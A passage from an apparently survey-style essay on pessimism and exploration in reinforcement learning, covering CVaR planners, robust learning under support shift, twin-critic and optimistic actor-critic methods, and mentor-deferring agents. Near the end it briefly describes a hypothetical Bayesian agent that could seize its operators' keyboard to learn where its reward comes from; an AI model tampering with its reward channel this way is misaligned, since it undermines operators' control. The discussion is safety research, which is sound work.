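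Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude that their results point towards less exploration by risk-averse agents, but their first experiment gives this little support. In a small grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically, with only a minor difference in the number of falls. Only the uncertainty-seeking agents had clearly higher regret, because they explored too much.

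The algorithm in that experiment also could not show much about the value of information. It estimates each action's value separately under every model but chooses one action per state for all of them, so it plans as if it will never learn which model is true. The agent learns only as a by-product of acting, and then plans again. In the second experiment, on pricing financial options, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while the more averse agents, with β = −0.01 and −0.1, behaved much like an ordinary learner. More aversion should not produce less caution, so noise in the training probably accounts for some of these differences.

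Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, built a planner that anticipates learning. It maximises the CVaR of the total return, so it guards against bad luck within a model as well as against bad models. They show that this is equivalent to a game against an adversary who can make bad models and bad transitions more likely, as long as the probability of any complete history rises by a factor of at most 1/α. The planner tracks how much of this budget the adversary has left, so it can keep pursuing its original objective, like an agent that can commit to a plan. It searches the game by simulation because the full tree of histories is too large.

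In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its probability of winning, but its prior has a mean of 10/11 and puts most of the weight near 0 or 1, so one small bet is quite informative. The expected probability of winning the next round rises to 0.95 after a win and falls to 0.45 after a loss.

With α = 0.03, the planner nevertheless hardly bets and finishes with an average of 10.00. The chance of losing the first bet is about 9 per cent, so the worst 3 per cent of games can all open with a loss, and even a bet of 1 lowers the score. With α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the chance of an opening loss only to 0.45, and the planner does bet. It finishes with 46.8 on average, compared with 59.4 for a planner that maximises the expected return. In the worst fifth of games it averages 20.1, compared with 17.1 for the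 other planner. As with the first pull of a slot machine, whether the planner makes the first bet depends on how α compares with the probability of a loss.

The second test was a car journey over four types of road whose travel times the planner had to learn. Rigter and colleagues ran each planner on 2,000 journeys, with the true travel times drawn from the prior. The last row of the table is for a planner that uses CVaR but treats the average model as certain.

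| Planner | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Average of all journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected return | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Bayes-adaptive CVaR, α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Bayes-adaptive CVaR, α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| CVaR on the average model, α = 0.2 | 4.2 | 20.4 | 36.6 |

The planner that ignored model uncertainty did worse on all three measures than the Bayes-adaptive planner with the same α. Accounting for model uncertainty evidently helps, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from learning during the journey and how much from choosing safer roads at the start. Testing a planner that has the same beliefs but cannot respond to new observations would separate the two. Research on computing such criteria also continues. Delage lists two papers on optimising CVaR in Markov decision processes that were accepted at the 2026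 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to treat unfamiliar situations cautiously or boldly, without giving them a formula for this. They first trained 20 networks to choose between urns containing red, green and white marbles, whose rewards were −1, 1 and 0. The networks' valuations were similar for urns like those in training but differed for urns with marbles of a new colour. A second agent, which received only the average and the spread of these valuations, then trained on urns that also contained blue marbles. Blue marbles carried a negative reward in one version of this training and a positive reward in the other.

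Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the trained agents on yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system. The networks disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles grew. Agents for which blue marbles had been bad tended to avoid urns with yellow marbles, while those for which blue marbles had been good tended to choose them. The agents had learned what disagreement between the networks usually meant for their rewards.

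These were single choices from fully described urns, so the agents had nothing to gain from exploring. Grau-Moya and colleagues also designed a 20-step version, in which an agent has to draw marbles to discover what an urn contains, and a grid world in which it can walk up to marbles of an unknown colour and collect them. But in the grid-world training every blue marble had a reward of −1, so collecting one to find out was always a mistake, and the cautious agent had no reason to learn to test. To learn to be both cautious and curious, an agent would need training in which new colours are sometimes good and collecting one marble shows whether its colour is good.

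### When the worst case lies out of reach

In the problems discussed so far, an agent that wanted to learn could always do so by accepting some loss. More recent work on robust planning has found problems in which the agent cannot learn, however large a loss it accepts. Lu and colleagues study a learner that practises in a training environment, such as a simulator, and is scored on the worst environment within a distance ρ of the training one. Earlier theoretical work had mostly assumed that the learner could query any state or already had data covering all the important ones. Lu and colleagues study the case where it has to collect the data by acting.

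The hard example has two states, good and bad, and three steps. The learner receives a reward of 1 for each step in the good state and 0 for each step in the bad one. In the training environment, it starts in the good state and always stays there. In the worst case, it moves to the bad state with probability ρ. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with high probability p and the other with a lower probability q, but the learner does not know which is which.

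Suppose ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. In the worst case, the learner is in the bad state at the second step with probability 0.1, and the better action then raises its chance of returning by 0.4. Choosing the wrong action lowers the robust value of its policy by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Because training never takes it to the bad state, the learner can only guess which action is better, and it loses 0.02 per episode on average, or 20,000 over a million episodes. Lu and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm's accumulated loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes in at least one of the two versions of this problem. They call the cause support shift, because the worst case reaches states that have zero probability in the training environment.

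Unlike the maxmin agent, which refused to try the slot machine, this learner cannot find out about the bad state however much it explores, because neither of its actions in the good state ever leads there. Learning is still slow if the bad state is merely very hard to reach. If the training environment moves the learner there with probability 2⁻²⁰ per step, the first visit takes about a million steps on average. A learner that could query the bad state directly would soon learn which action was better there.

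The problem disappears if the worst state is one in which there is nothing to learn. Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest robust value of any state is zero, as when a robot has broken down and no action can earn any more reward. The worst case then shifts probability to that state, and the learner needs no data about it because its value is already known. Under this assumption, they give an algorithm whose accumulated loss grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. They also report a basic error in an earlier paper that claimed a similar rate without the assumption.

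Their algorithm combines pessimism and optimism. It scores each action by its value under the worst shift in the transition probabilities, adds a bonus that is larger for actions it has tried less often, and takes the action with the highest total. The worst case represents how the environment may change after training, which the learner cannot find out by practicing more in the training environment. The bonus encourages the learner to try actions whose effects in the training environment it does not yet know well. A planner that was pessimistic about both kinds of uncertainty would lack this incentive to explore.

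A more pessimistic learner may need less data. For tasks with H steps, the number of episodes required is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to H² × min(H, 1/ρ) times the number of states times the number of actions. With 20 steps, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts that number to about a tenth. If the worst case can send the learner to a dead end with probability one half at every step, rewards late in the task count for little, so knowing how to earn them has little value.

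Lu and colleagues apply the algorithm to stock control, where a firm learns how much to order from simulated or past demand but wants to be safe if demand shifts. The condition holds because they model an excessive backlog as an emergency state from which the firm does not recover. A designer should check the condition in other tasks, because some failures are recoverable. For example, a vehicle that has skidded off the road still has better and worse ways of getting back, and an agent whose training never includes a skid will not learn which are better.

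*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) extends the hardness result to several agents that learn together. It finds the same failure under support shift. Even without that shift, when tasks are long enough, the unavoidable loss depends on the number of joint actions, which is nearly ten million for ten agents with five actions each.

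These results depend on evaluating the learner in environments other than the one that supplies its data. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) contrasts this arrangement, in which an agent trains in a simulation and then acts in the physical world, with learning directly from the real world. The hard example with two states would be much less of a problem for an agent that learned directly from the real world. If the agent sometimes ended up in the bad state, it could try both actions there and find the better one, and if it never did, not knowing which action was better would not reduce its reward.

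## Pessimistic value estimates in deep reinforcement learning

Unlike the planners in the last section, many learning agents have no explicit model of their environment. In actor-critic algorithms, one neural network, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates. Researchers often test these algorithms on simulated robots that have to learn to walk or run. Many of the algorithms train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates. Designers adopted this rule to correct an estimation error, but it can also stop an agent from exploring.

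### Why two critics

A critic's ratings contain errors, and an agent that picks the highest-rated action tends to pick one whose error is favourable. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, start from this effect. If Q(a) is the true worth of action a and εₐ is an error that averages zero, then

E[maxₐ (Q(a) + εₐ)] ≥ maxₐ Q(a).

The overstatement also spreads, because a critic learns to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted rating of the next action. One overrated action therefore raises the ratings of every action that leads to it. Fujimoto and colleagues compared an established algorithm's ratings with the returns it earned on two simulated walking and hopping tasks, and the ratings were clearly too high.

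Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and updates both using the lower of their two ratings of the next action. This may understate values, but they consider understatement much less harmful than overstatement, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another widely used algorithm, uses the lower rating to train the actor as well as the critics.

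The table shows how well this works in a simple case where every action's true value is 0, each critic's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent picks the action with the highest score. Each entry is that action's average score.

| Actions available | One critic | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
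| 10 | 1.54 | 0.67 |

The right amount of pessimism varies from task to task. Using the lower value estimate introduces an error when there is only one action, removes most of the error when there are two, and still overstates the value when there are ten.

### The action that the agent never tries

Suppose both critics rate a familiar action at 5, but one rates a doubtful action at 8 and the other rates it at 4. The agent uses the lower rating, so it rejects the doubtful action. As in the slot machine example, it then collects no data about the action it rejected. Nothing directly corrects either rating, so the critics may go on disagreeing and the agent may keep rejecting the action. If the action is really worth 7, the agent loses 2 each time it does so.

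*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls this pessimistic underexploration. It points out that the lower of two ratings equals their mean minus their standard deviation. Here the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so the agent in effect subtracts 2 from the doubtful action's mean rating because the critics disagree.

Simulated robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn each joint. The actor usually draws its action at random from a bell-shaped distribution, so it sometimes tries something new. But as it learns to maximise the lower estimate, the distribution narrows around that estimate's peak. If the peak is an error, the agent needs to try actions far from it to find out, which it rarely does. SAC rewards the actor for keeping some randomness, which stops the distribution from collapsing but does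 not direct the search to where the critics' estimates are wrong.

There is little direct evidence for this. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower estimate and the actor's distribution in six randomly chosen states from SAC's training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The problem appears in one of the six plots, so it evidently can happen in practice, but six plots cannot establish how often it happens or how much it reduces reward.

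### Acting on a high estimate, learning from a low one

An agent could simply trust the higher rating, but that would bring back the overstatement. Ciosek and colleagues' algorithm, optimistic actor-critic (OAC), uses different estimates for acting and for learning:

1. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the two ratings, and from them an upper estimate, μ + βσ, with β above zero.
2. It finds the direction in which the upper estimate rises fastest from the actor's average action.
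3. It shifts the actor's distribution a limited distance in that direction and draws an action from there.
4. It stores the result, then trains the critics and the actor on lower estimates as before.

The upper estimate can affect what the agent learns only through the data it helps collect. If the doubtful action turns out badly, the critics learn that, and the agent's only loss is from trying it.

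In the main experiments, OAC used a β of 4.66 to choose actions and μ − 3.65σ to update the actor. The doubtful action would score about 15.3 for exploration and −1.3 in the actor's updates. OAC was thus more optimistic than SAC when it collected data and more pessimistic when it updated the actor.

OAC helps least when the actor has already settled tightly on a false peak. It measures the shift in standard deviations of the actor's own distribution, so the shift shrinks as the distribution narrows.

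On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot and the hardest of the five tasks, OAC finished with an average return of 5,033 ± 147, compared with 4,586 ± 117 for SAC (90 per cent confidence intervals). It did somewhat better than SAC on Ant, reached a very good final result on Hopper and equalled SAC on Walker. On HalfCheetah, the results varied too much to tell which did better. Ciosek and colleagues also tested a version that shifted the distribution to increase the lower estimate instead of the upper one. Using the upper estimate gave better results on Humanoid but made little or no difference on the other tasks, so optimism itself clearly helped on only one task.

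### Choosing the degree of optimism during training

In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed degree of optimism suits every task. When they trained optimistic and pessimistic versions of the same algorithm, the optimistic one did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper.

Their algorithm, TOP, treats the choice as a two-armed bandit problem. Before each episode, it picks either a pessimistic setting or one that uses the plain average of the critics' estimates. Moskovitz and colleagues call the average optimistic because maximising over it still overstates values. If the total reward rises from one episode to the next, TOP becomes more likely to pick the same setting again, and if the reward falls, less likely. In the example, the doubtful action's average estimate is 6, so even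 this mild optimism would make the agent prefer it to the familiar action.

TOP matched the better fixed version on both HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Ant it grew more pessimistic for the first half of training and more optimistic after that. TOP did significantly better than TD3 on six of seven tasks, but part of the gain comes from its new critics, which predict the whole distribution of returns. On Ant, TD3 scored 4,242. Adding only the new critics raised this to 5,642, adding only the adaptive choice raised it to 6,096, and adding both raised it to 6,336.

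*Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) points out that TOP, unlike OAC, uses the same setting for acting and for learning. It also warns that OAC can explore too aggressively. TOP's feedback is also crude, because an episode's reward may rise for many reasons, and a useful experiment may lower it before the benefit appears.

### Less caution where predictions fail

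In Zhou, Zeng and colleagues' *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (2019), the degree of caution varies from one state and action to another. The agent learns several models of its environment, uses them to imagine what will follow an action, and scores the action by the mean of the resulting estimates minus α times their standard deviation. The agent then adjusts α to

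max{0, α₀ (1 − d²/Z)},

where d is the distance between the state that the models predicted and the one that followed, Z is a scaling constant, and α₀ is full caution. Caution is close to zero early in training, when predictions are poor, and rises as they improve.

With α₀ = 1.5, for example, the doubtful action would score 6 − 1.5 × 2 = 3 under full caution. Once d² exceeds two thirds of Z, its score is above 5 and the agent prefers it to the familiar action.

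On the Hopper task, with α fixed at 2, performance soon stabilised but stayed poor because the agent explored too little. With α fixed at 0.5, performance fluctuated more. With an adjustable α, it improved quickly and stayed stable. The method also won a 2019 competition to control a simulated human body. The winning agent fell in 1.3 per cent of 5,000 trials, compared with 15 per cent for an agent that Zhou and colleagues had trained with an older algorithm, although the adjustable caution was not the only difference between the two. Similarly, they trained the agent without a penalty on muscle effort and added the penalty later, because a heavy penalty kept the agent from discovering efficient ways of walking.

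The formula has two weaknesses. First, the agent can measure d only for an action it has taken, so its first try of an action still depends on chance. Second, d includes randomness as well as model uncertainty, so the agent would stay bold in an inherently unpredictable part of the environment however much it had learned.

### One parameter for seeking and avoiding uncertainty

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, separate these two kinds of uncertainty. They derive a recursive equation for the variance of a policy's value that comes only from not knowing the right model. An earlier equation gave only an upper limit, which in their small worked example is 21.3 when the true variance is 15.7. Their agent then maximises

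average value across models + λ × (standard deviation across models).

The agent seeks uncertainty when λ is positive, which suits learning by interaction, and avoids it when λ is negative, which suits learning from stored data. The doubtful action scores 8 with λ = 1 and 4 with λ = −1.

They tested the positive setting on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step. To reach the only reward, it must go right every time, and each move right carries a small penalty. With 20 rows, an agent that moved at random would find the reward once in half a million episodes at best. Agents that added a bonus for uncertainty learned faster than one that acted on a randomly drawn plausible model, and the version with the new variance estimate lost the least reward overall.

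The designer sets λ in Luis and colleagues' method, but in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) the agent learns a similar parameter, τ. O'Donoghue applies the exponential criterion that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used, in its uncertainty-seeking form. If beliefs about a value are normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is μ + σ²/(2τ). The actor maximises this optimistic score while a second process adjusts τ to minimise it, which keeps the bonus no larger than necessary. O'Donoghue reports good results on DeepSea and improved performance on Atari games.

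### Recent tests of optimism

Later tests have not consistently reproduced OAC's advantage over SAC. Moskovitz and colleagues reran both algorithms in 2021, and *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reran them on newer versions of the tasks. The table gives average returns, which are comparable only within each test.

| Task | SAC, 2021 test | OAC, 2021 test | SAC, 2025 test | OAC, 2025 test |
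|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,421 | 4,761 | 5,307 | 5,867 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,815 | 11,723 | 5,410 | 5,211 |
| Walker2d | 4,984 | 4,786 | 3,939 | 4,113 |
| Humanoid | 5,315 | 5,349 | 5,087 | 4,850 |

OAC led on Ant in both 2021 and 2025. On Humanoid, where it had originally done best, it was level with SAC in 2021 and behind in 2025. The 2025 paper's own algorithm explores with a blend of an optimistic and a pessimistic policy. It beat SAC on all four tasks, but its lead was larger than the variation in either algorithm's results only on Humanoid, where it led by 615 points.

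The best recent evidence for less pessimism comes from agents that have trouble collecting good data. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1 per cent of its usual size, which would let it run on a robot with less computation. Performance and the critics' value estimates both fell. To test whether the small actors were collecting poor data, the researchers trained a full-sized actor on data that small ones had gathered. The full-sized actor did worse when the data came from smaller actors. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-sized actor's data.

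They then used the mean or the higher of the two ratings instead of the lower one. This was the most effective remedy they found, and on one hopping task it sometimes made small actors outperform the full-sized agent that used the lower rating. Using the mean also helped when they hid two thirds of the actor's inputs. The benefit was smaller for agents that learned from images.

However, several standard ways of stabilising the critics also reduced the underestimation but hardly improved performance, so higher ratings alone were not enough. Using the mean or the maximum changes both what the critics learn and which actions the agent tries, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration.

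Other recent work still uses optimism. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that must limit its costs explores using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) proves that an actor-critic algorithm can learn efficiently in a broad class of environments. The algorithm's critic is optimistic because it adds a bonus for actions whose effects are uncertain.

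However, *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball et al., 2020) found that estimation errors harm optimistic agents much more in deep reinforcement learning than in small problems, though reducing the errors made optimism competitive. O'Donoghue notes that some of the field's most impressive results came from agents that explored only by adding simple random variation to their actions, or that learned extensively from human data. Explicit optimism seems most useful where rewards are hard to find or the actor collects poor data. On the standard walking and running tasks, its benefit is small and varies from test to test.

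### From stored data to interaction

Pessimism makes more sense for an agent that learns only from stored data, such as records of how people drove a vehicle. If such an agent overrates an action that is missing from the records, it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action. Designers therefore use lower estimates, penalise high ratings for unfamiliar actions, or keep the agent's behaviour close to that in the records. If the designer later lets the agent interact with the environment, it can test unfamiliar actions, but its old, low ratings make it less likely to do so.

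*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the pessimism that a critic carries over from training on stored data. Its method trains only the actor on stored data and starts a new critic when interaction begins. The new critic's value estimates rose quickly, while those of a carried-over critic stayed lower throughout. The new critic was also more accurate, so the old one had been too pessimistic.

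The algorithms in that experiment had no explicit penalty for uncertainty. The paper assumes that the problem arises because stored data contain many poor attempts, whose low returns spread through the critic's ratings as it learns. If so, removing deliberate caution from training on stored data would not fix the problem.

A new critic is untrained, which can be harmful, so *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value network and trains it in a separate phase before the main period of interaction. Exploring too freely is also harmful. In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, Wang, White and White (2025) report that many algorithms either get worse when interaction begins, because exploration overrides what they learned from the stored data, or improve very slowly. Their algorithm gradually allows more exploration, based on the agent's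 measured performance.

These remedies conflict, and which one works may depend on what the agent starts with. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training should preserve the agent's learned policy or the stored data, whichever is stronger, while leaving the agent able to change. The results strongly agreed with this idea in 45 of 63 cases and contradicted it in 3. On this view, discarding an inherited critic is not always right, even if the critic is too pessimistic.

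### Correcting a bias and guarding against a wrong model

Taking the lower of two critics' value estimates looks like the maxmin rule with two priors, each assigning probability one to a different critic being right. The agent applies the rule separately in every state, so the worst case can come from different critics in different states, as in a rectangular set. Fujimoto and colleagues also note that the rule favours states whose values are less uncertain, which makes updates safer, but they call this a secondary benefit.

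The amount of caution that comes from a considered aversion to model uncertainty depends on which models the agent finds plausible and how much it minds being wrong. A correction for errors in the value estimates depends instead on the size of those errors and the number of actions, as in the first table. If the critics estimated average returns perfectly, the correction would be unnecessary, but an agent that disliked depending on an unknown model could still have reason to be cautious.

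Disagreement between critics is also a poor measure of model uncertainty. OAC's two critics learn from the same data and targets, so they can share a mistake. If both rate an action at 3 when it is worth 9, the upper estimate is also 3, and optimism based on their disagreement gives the agent no reason to try the action. A carefully chosen set of priors would include the possibility that the action is good.

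Unlike the maxmin agent at the slot machine, an agent that follows the lower of two critics' estimates does not consider what it could learn from a test. Each critic estimates the return from an action if the agent keeps following its current policy, so the estimate leaves out any improvement in the policy that the result might bring. The agent is therefore more like the cautious controller that looked one step ahead.

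The resemblance is closer when an agent learns from stored data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes pessimism in this setting as consistent with rational choice by an uncertainty-averse agent. It also reports that pessimistic, optimistic and neutral rules all have the best possible worst-case guarantee for bandit problems with stored data, and that each can beat the others in particular cases. The guarantee therefore does not favour pessimism in these problems, and choosing it reflects a preference or a guess about the case at hand.

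The distinction matters when a designer wants the agent to explore more. Most of the experiments above judge an agent by its average return after training in a simulator, where a failed trial does little harm, so acting on an upper estimate is consistent with the designer's aim. If the trials take place on a real robot or a patient, the results during training matter too, and an agent that is averse to model uncertainty may have good reason to refuse a trial. Making the agent act on an upper estimate would get it to explore by overriding that aversion.

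## A pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor

A designer can leave an agent's caution in place and let someone else do the exploring. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst case but can at any step ask a mentor to choose its action. The mentor may be any person or program that the designers trust.

### Pessimism over the likeliest models

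The agent starts with a finite or countably infinite list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. It gives each model a positive weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected discounted reward over those models is highest. In effect, this is the maxmin rule with one prior for each selected model, where each prior assigns its model probability 1.

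The slot machines show how cautious the pessimistic agent is. The known machine pays 0.5 a round, and the new one pays either 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose the agent considers both models of the new machine equally likely, has β = 0.95 and uses a discount factor of 0.9 per round. It has to keep both models to cover 95 per cent of its beliefs. If it tries the new machine once and then plays the better one, its discounted average per round is 0.9 if the new machine is good and 0.46 if it is bad. The agent judges this plan by its worst case, which is below the 0.5 from the known machine, so it stays with the known machine.

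Being more patient would not change the agent's choice, because every model it keeps counts in full, however small its weight. In this respect it resembles the maxmin agent whose lowest probability for a good machine was zero. But β lets it drop unlikely models. If it gave the good model a weight of 0.96, it would keep only that model and play the new machine without the mentor's help.

### When the agent asks

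The agent also keeps a list of mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask for help, it goes through these steps:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current weights.
2. It calculates X, the value that this mentor would obtain in this world from now on.
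3. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a random positive number Z, and defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to always play the new machine or always play the known one. The agent draws Z uniformly from 0 to 2, and its worst-case value is Y = 0.5. With probability 0.25, it draws the good model and the mentor who plays the new machine, so X = 0.9. It then asks the mentor if Z is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2. No other pair of model and mentor gives an X above 0.5. Until it gets its first answer, the agent therefore asks with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 in each round, or once in 20 rounds on average.

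If the mentor then plays the new machine and receives 0.9, the agent drops the bad model and plays that machine from then on. If the mentor receives 0.1, the agent goes back to the known machine and earns more than the mentor would. But if the mentor plays the known machine, the agent concludes that this mentor always plays it. After that, X cannot exceed 0.5, and the agent never asks again.

Like the manager who took a percentile only after learning the running cost, this agent is cautious when it acts but averages over its beliefs when it decides whether to learn. The noise Z can be very small, so the agent will ask again if the mentor keeps any advantage, however slight, but it stops asking as the advantage disappears because Z is never zero.

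### Why the agent catches up with its mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's to within any positive margin, however small, and that the chance of asking goes to zero. They assume that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's policy. They also assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum, which ensures that a worst-case value of zero forces it to ask only finitely often.

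The proof starts from a result about Bayesian prediction. As data accumulate, each model either loses its weight or comes to agree with the truth about everything still to come. In the long run, all the weight is on models that agree with the truth, so the models the agent keeps agree with it. However, the data come only from the path the agent takes, so the agreement covers only that path. While the agent plays the known machine, both models of the new machine correctly predict a payment of 0.5. Both therefore agree with the truth in the required sense, although one of them is wrong about the new machine.

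Asking the mentor provides this missing information about the mentor's behaviour. Suppose the mentor's policy kept beating the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent would then keep deferring with a probability that stays above some positive number, so it would sometimes follow the mentor for several steps in a row. The models it keeps would have to become accurate about those steps. Copying the mentor for those steps would then have a worst-case value close to its true value, and the agent would do at least as well because it maximises worst-case value.

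Any remaining advantage for the mentor would have to come from later rewards. The same argument applies to longer and longer runs of steps, which pushes the advantage ever further into the future. With a discount of 0.9, rewards more than 50 steps away are worth at most about 0.005 in total, so eventually the remaining rewards are too small to produce the supposed margin.

### Leaving new events to the mentor

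Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it, but it must belong to a class defined by how much time and memory a computer needs to recognise it, and the agent's list of world-models must be rich enough to match that class. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will not cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first.

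This is because the list contains a doomsday version of the true model for every event in the class. The doomsday version makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence from before the event therefore can't change the ratio of the two models' weights. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday version, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or, if every policy scores zero, defers to the mentor.

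Let w be the true model's initial weight, and let c be the doomsday version's weight as a fraction of w. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a limit of 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If that raised w to 0.5, the agent could leave out fifty times as large a share of its beliefs.

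The list also includes models in which harmless or beneficial events lead to disaster. An agent this cautious treats an untried cure like an untried poison and leaves both to the mentor.

The theorem also limits only the agent's own steps. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, even though heads earns 1 and tails only ½. Whatever β is, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, so it does better than the mentor. An observer who counts the choices will eventually be 99 per cent certain that they do not come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

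If β is high enough and the theorem covers this event, the mentor, not the agent, will probably make the choice that convinces the observer. By then, the agent's choices may have brought the count close to the threshold. Anyone who relies on the mentor to avoid a disaster therefore has to trust the mentor in situations that the mentor would hardly ever reach alone.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would also outperform human mentors at harder tasks, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. They also discuss, without claiming to settle the matter, an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number they type at a keyboard. A Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would judge this test by the model in which satisfaction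 matters, so it would leave the keyboard alone.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results gives a rate of convergence. For example, the chance of asking at step t goes to zero whether it is 1/t or 1/√t, but over a million steps the agent would ask about 14 times in the first case and about 2,000 times in the second. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bounds for environments as general as theirs.

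The calculations are also infeasible except for very simple lists of models, since the exact weights depend on an infinite sum and the agent must compare policies over every possible future. A shorter list would help, but every proof assumes that the list includes the true environment. Cohen and Hutter mention a list of all the environments that a computer could simulate. This makes the assumption mild, but the calculations can't be done in practice. If the list omits the true environment, the weight may settle on a model that predicts badly, and the list may also lack the doomsday versions that the safety theorem requires.

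The guarantees also do not require the agent to discover anything that its mentor does not try. If the mentor always plays the known slot machine, the agent and the mentor both earn 0.5 a round forever, and every guarantee holds even if the new machine pays 0.9.

### An advisor who avoids traps

The lack of a finite-time bound reflects a real difficulty, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows with a two-action example. One action gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that does not know which is which can only guess. If it picks the first action with probability q, it falls into the trap with probability q when the first action leads there, and with probability 1 − q when the second does. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so no algorithm can do well in both environments.

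Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never destroys long-run value by entering a trap and that, with probability above some ε, it picks an action that is best in the long run. In the example, one delegation is enough to identify the safe action, because the advisor must take it.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to its beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability becomes very small.

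This agent is cautious in a narrower way than Cohen and Hutter's. It requires all its hypotheses about traps to agree, but it does not take a worst case over ordinary rewards. A disappointing pull of a slot machine loses 0.4 and does no lasting harm, so pessimism about the payoff does not stop the agent from trying it.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy for the true environment. With discount factor γ, the agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that the average regret per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a small probability. Making the horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on average regret and roughly doubles the number of delegations.

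The agent can end up much better than its advisor, who may act well only occasionally. But the advisor must sometimes show the best action, and this assumption removes the difficulty of discovering it. If the new slot machine is the better one and ε is 0.01, the advisor will play it at least once in 300 delegations with probability above 95 per cent. Cohen and Hutter do not require this of their mentor, but their guarantee is weaker.

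The result covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions. Ten times as many hypotheses raise the bound on regret by a factor of about 32 or more. The designer also has to set the algorithm for a particular horizon in advance.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A robot or a doctor rarely faces exactly the same situation twice, so an agent in their position cannot wait until it has seen the mentor act in every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. They call this assumption local generalisation.

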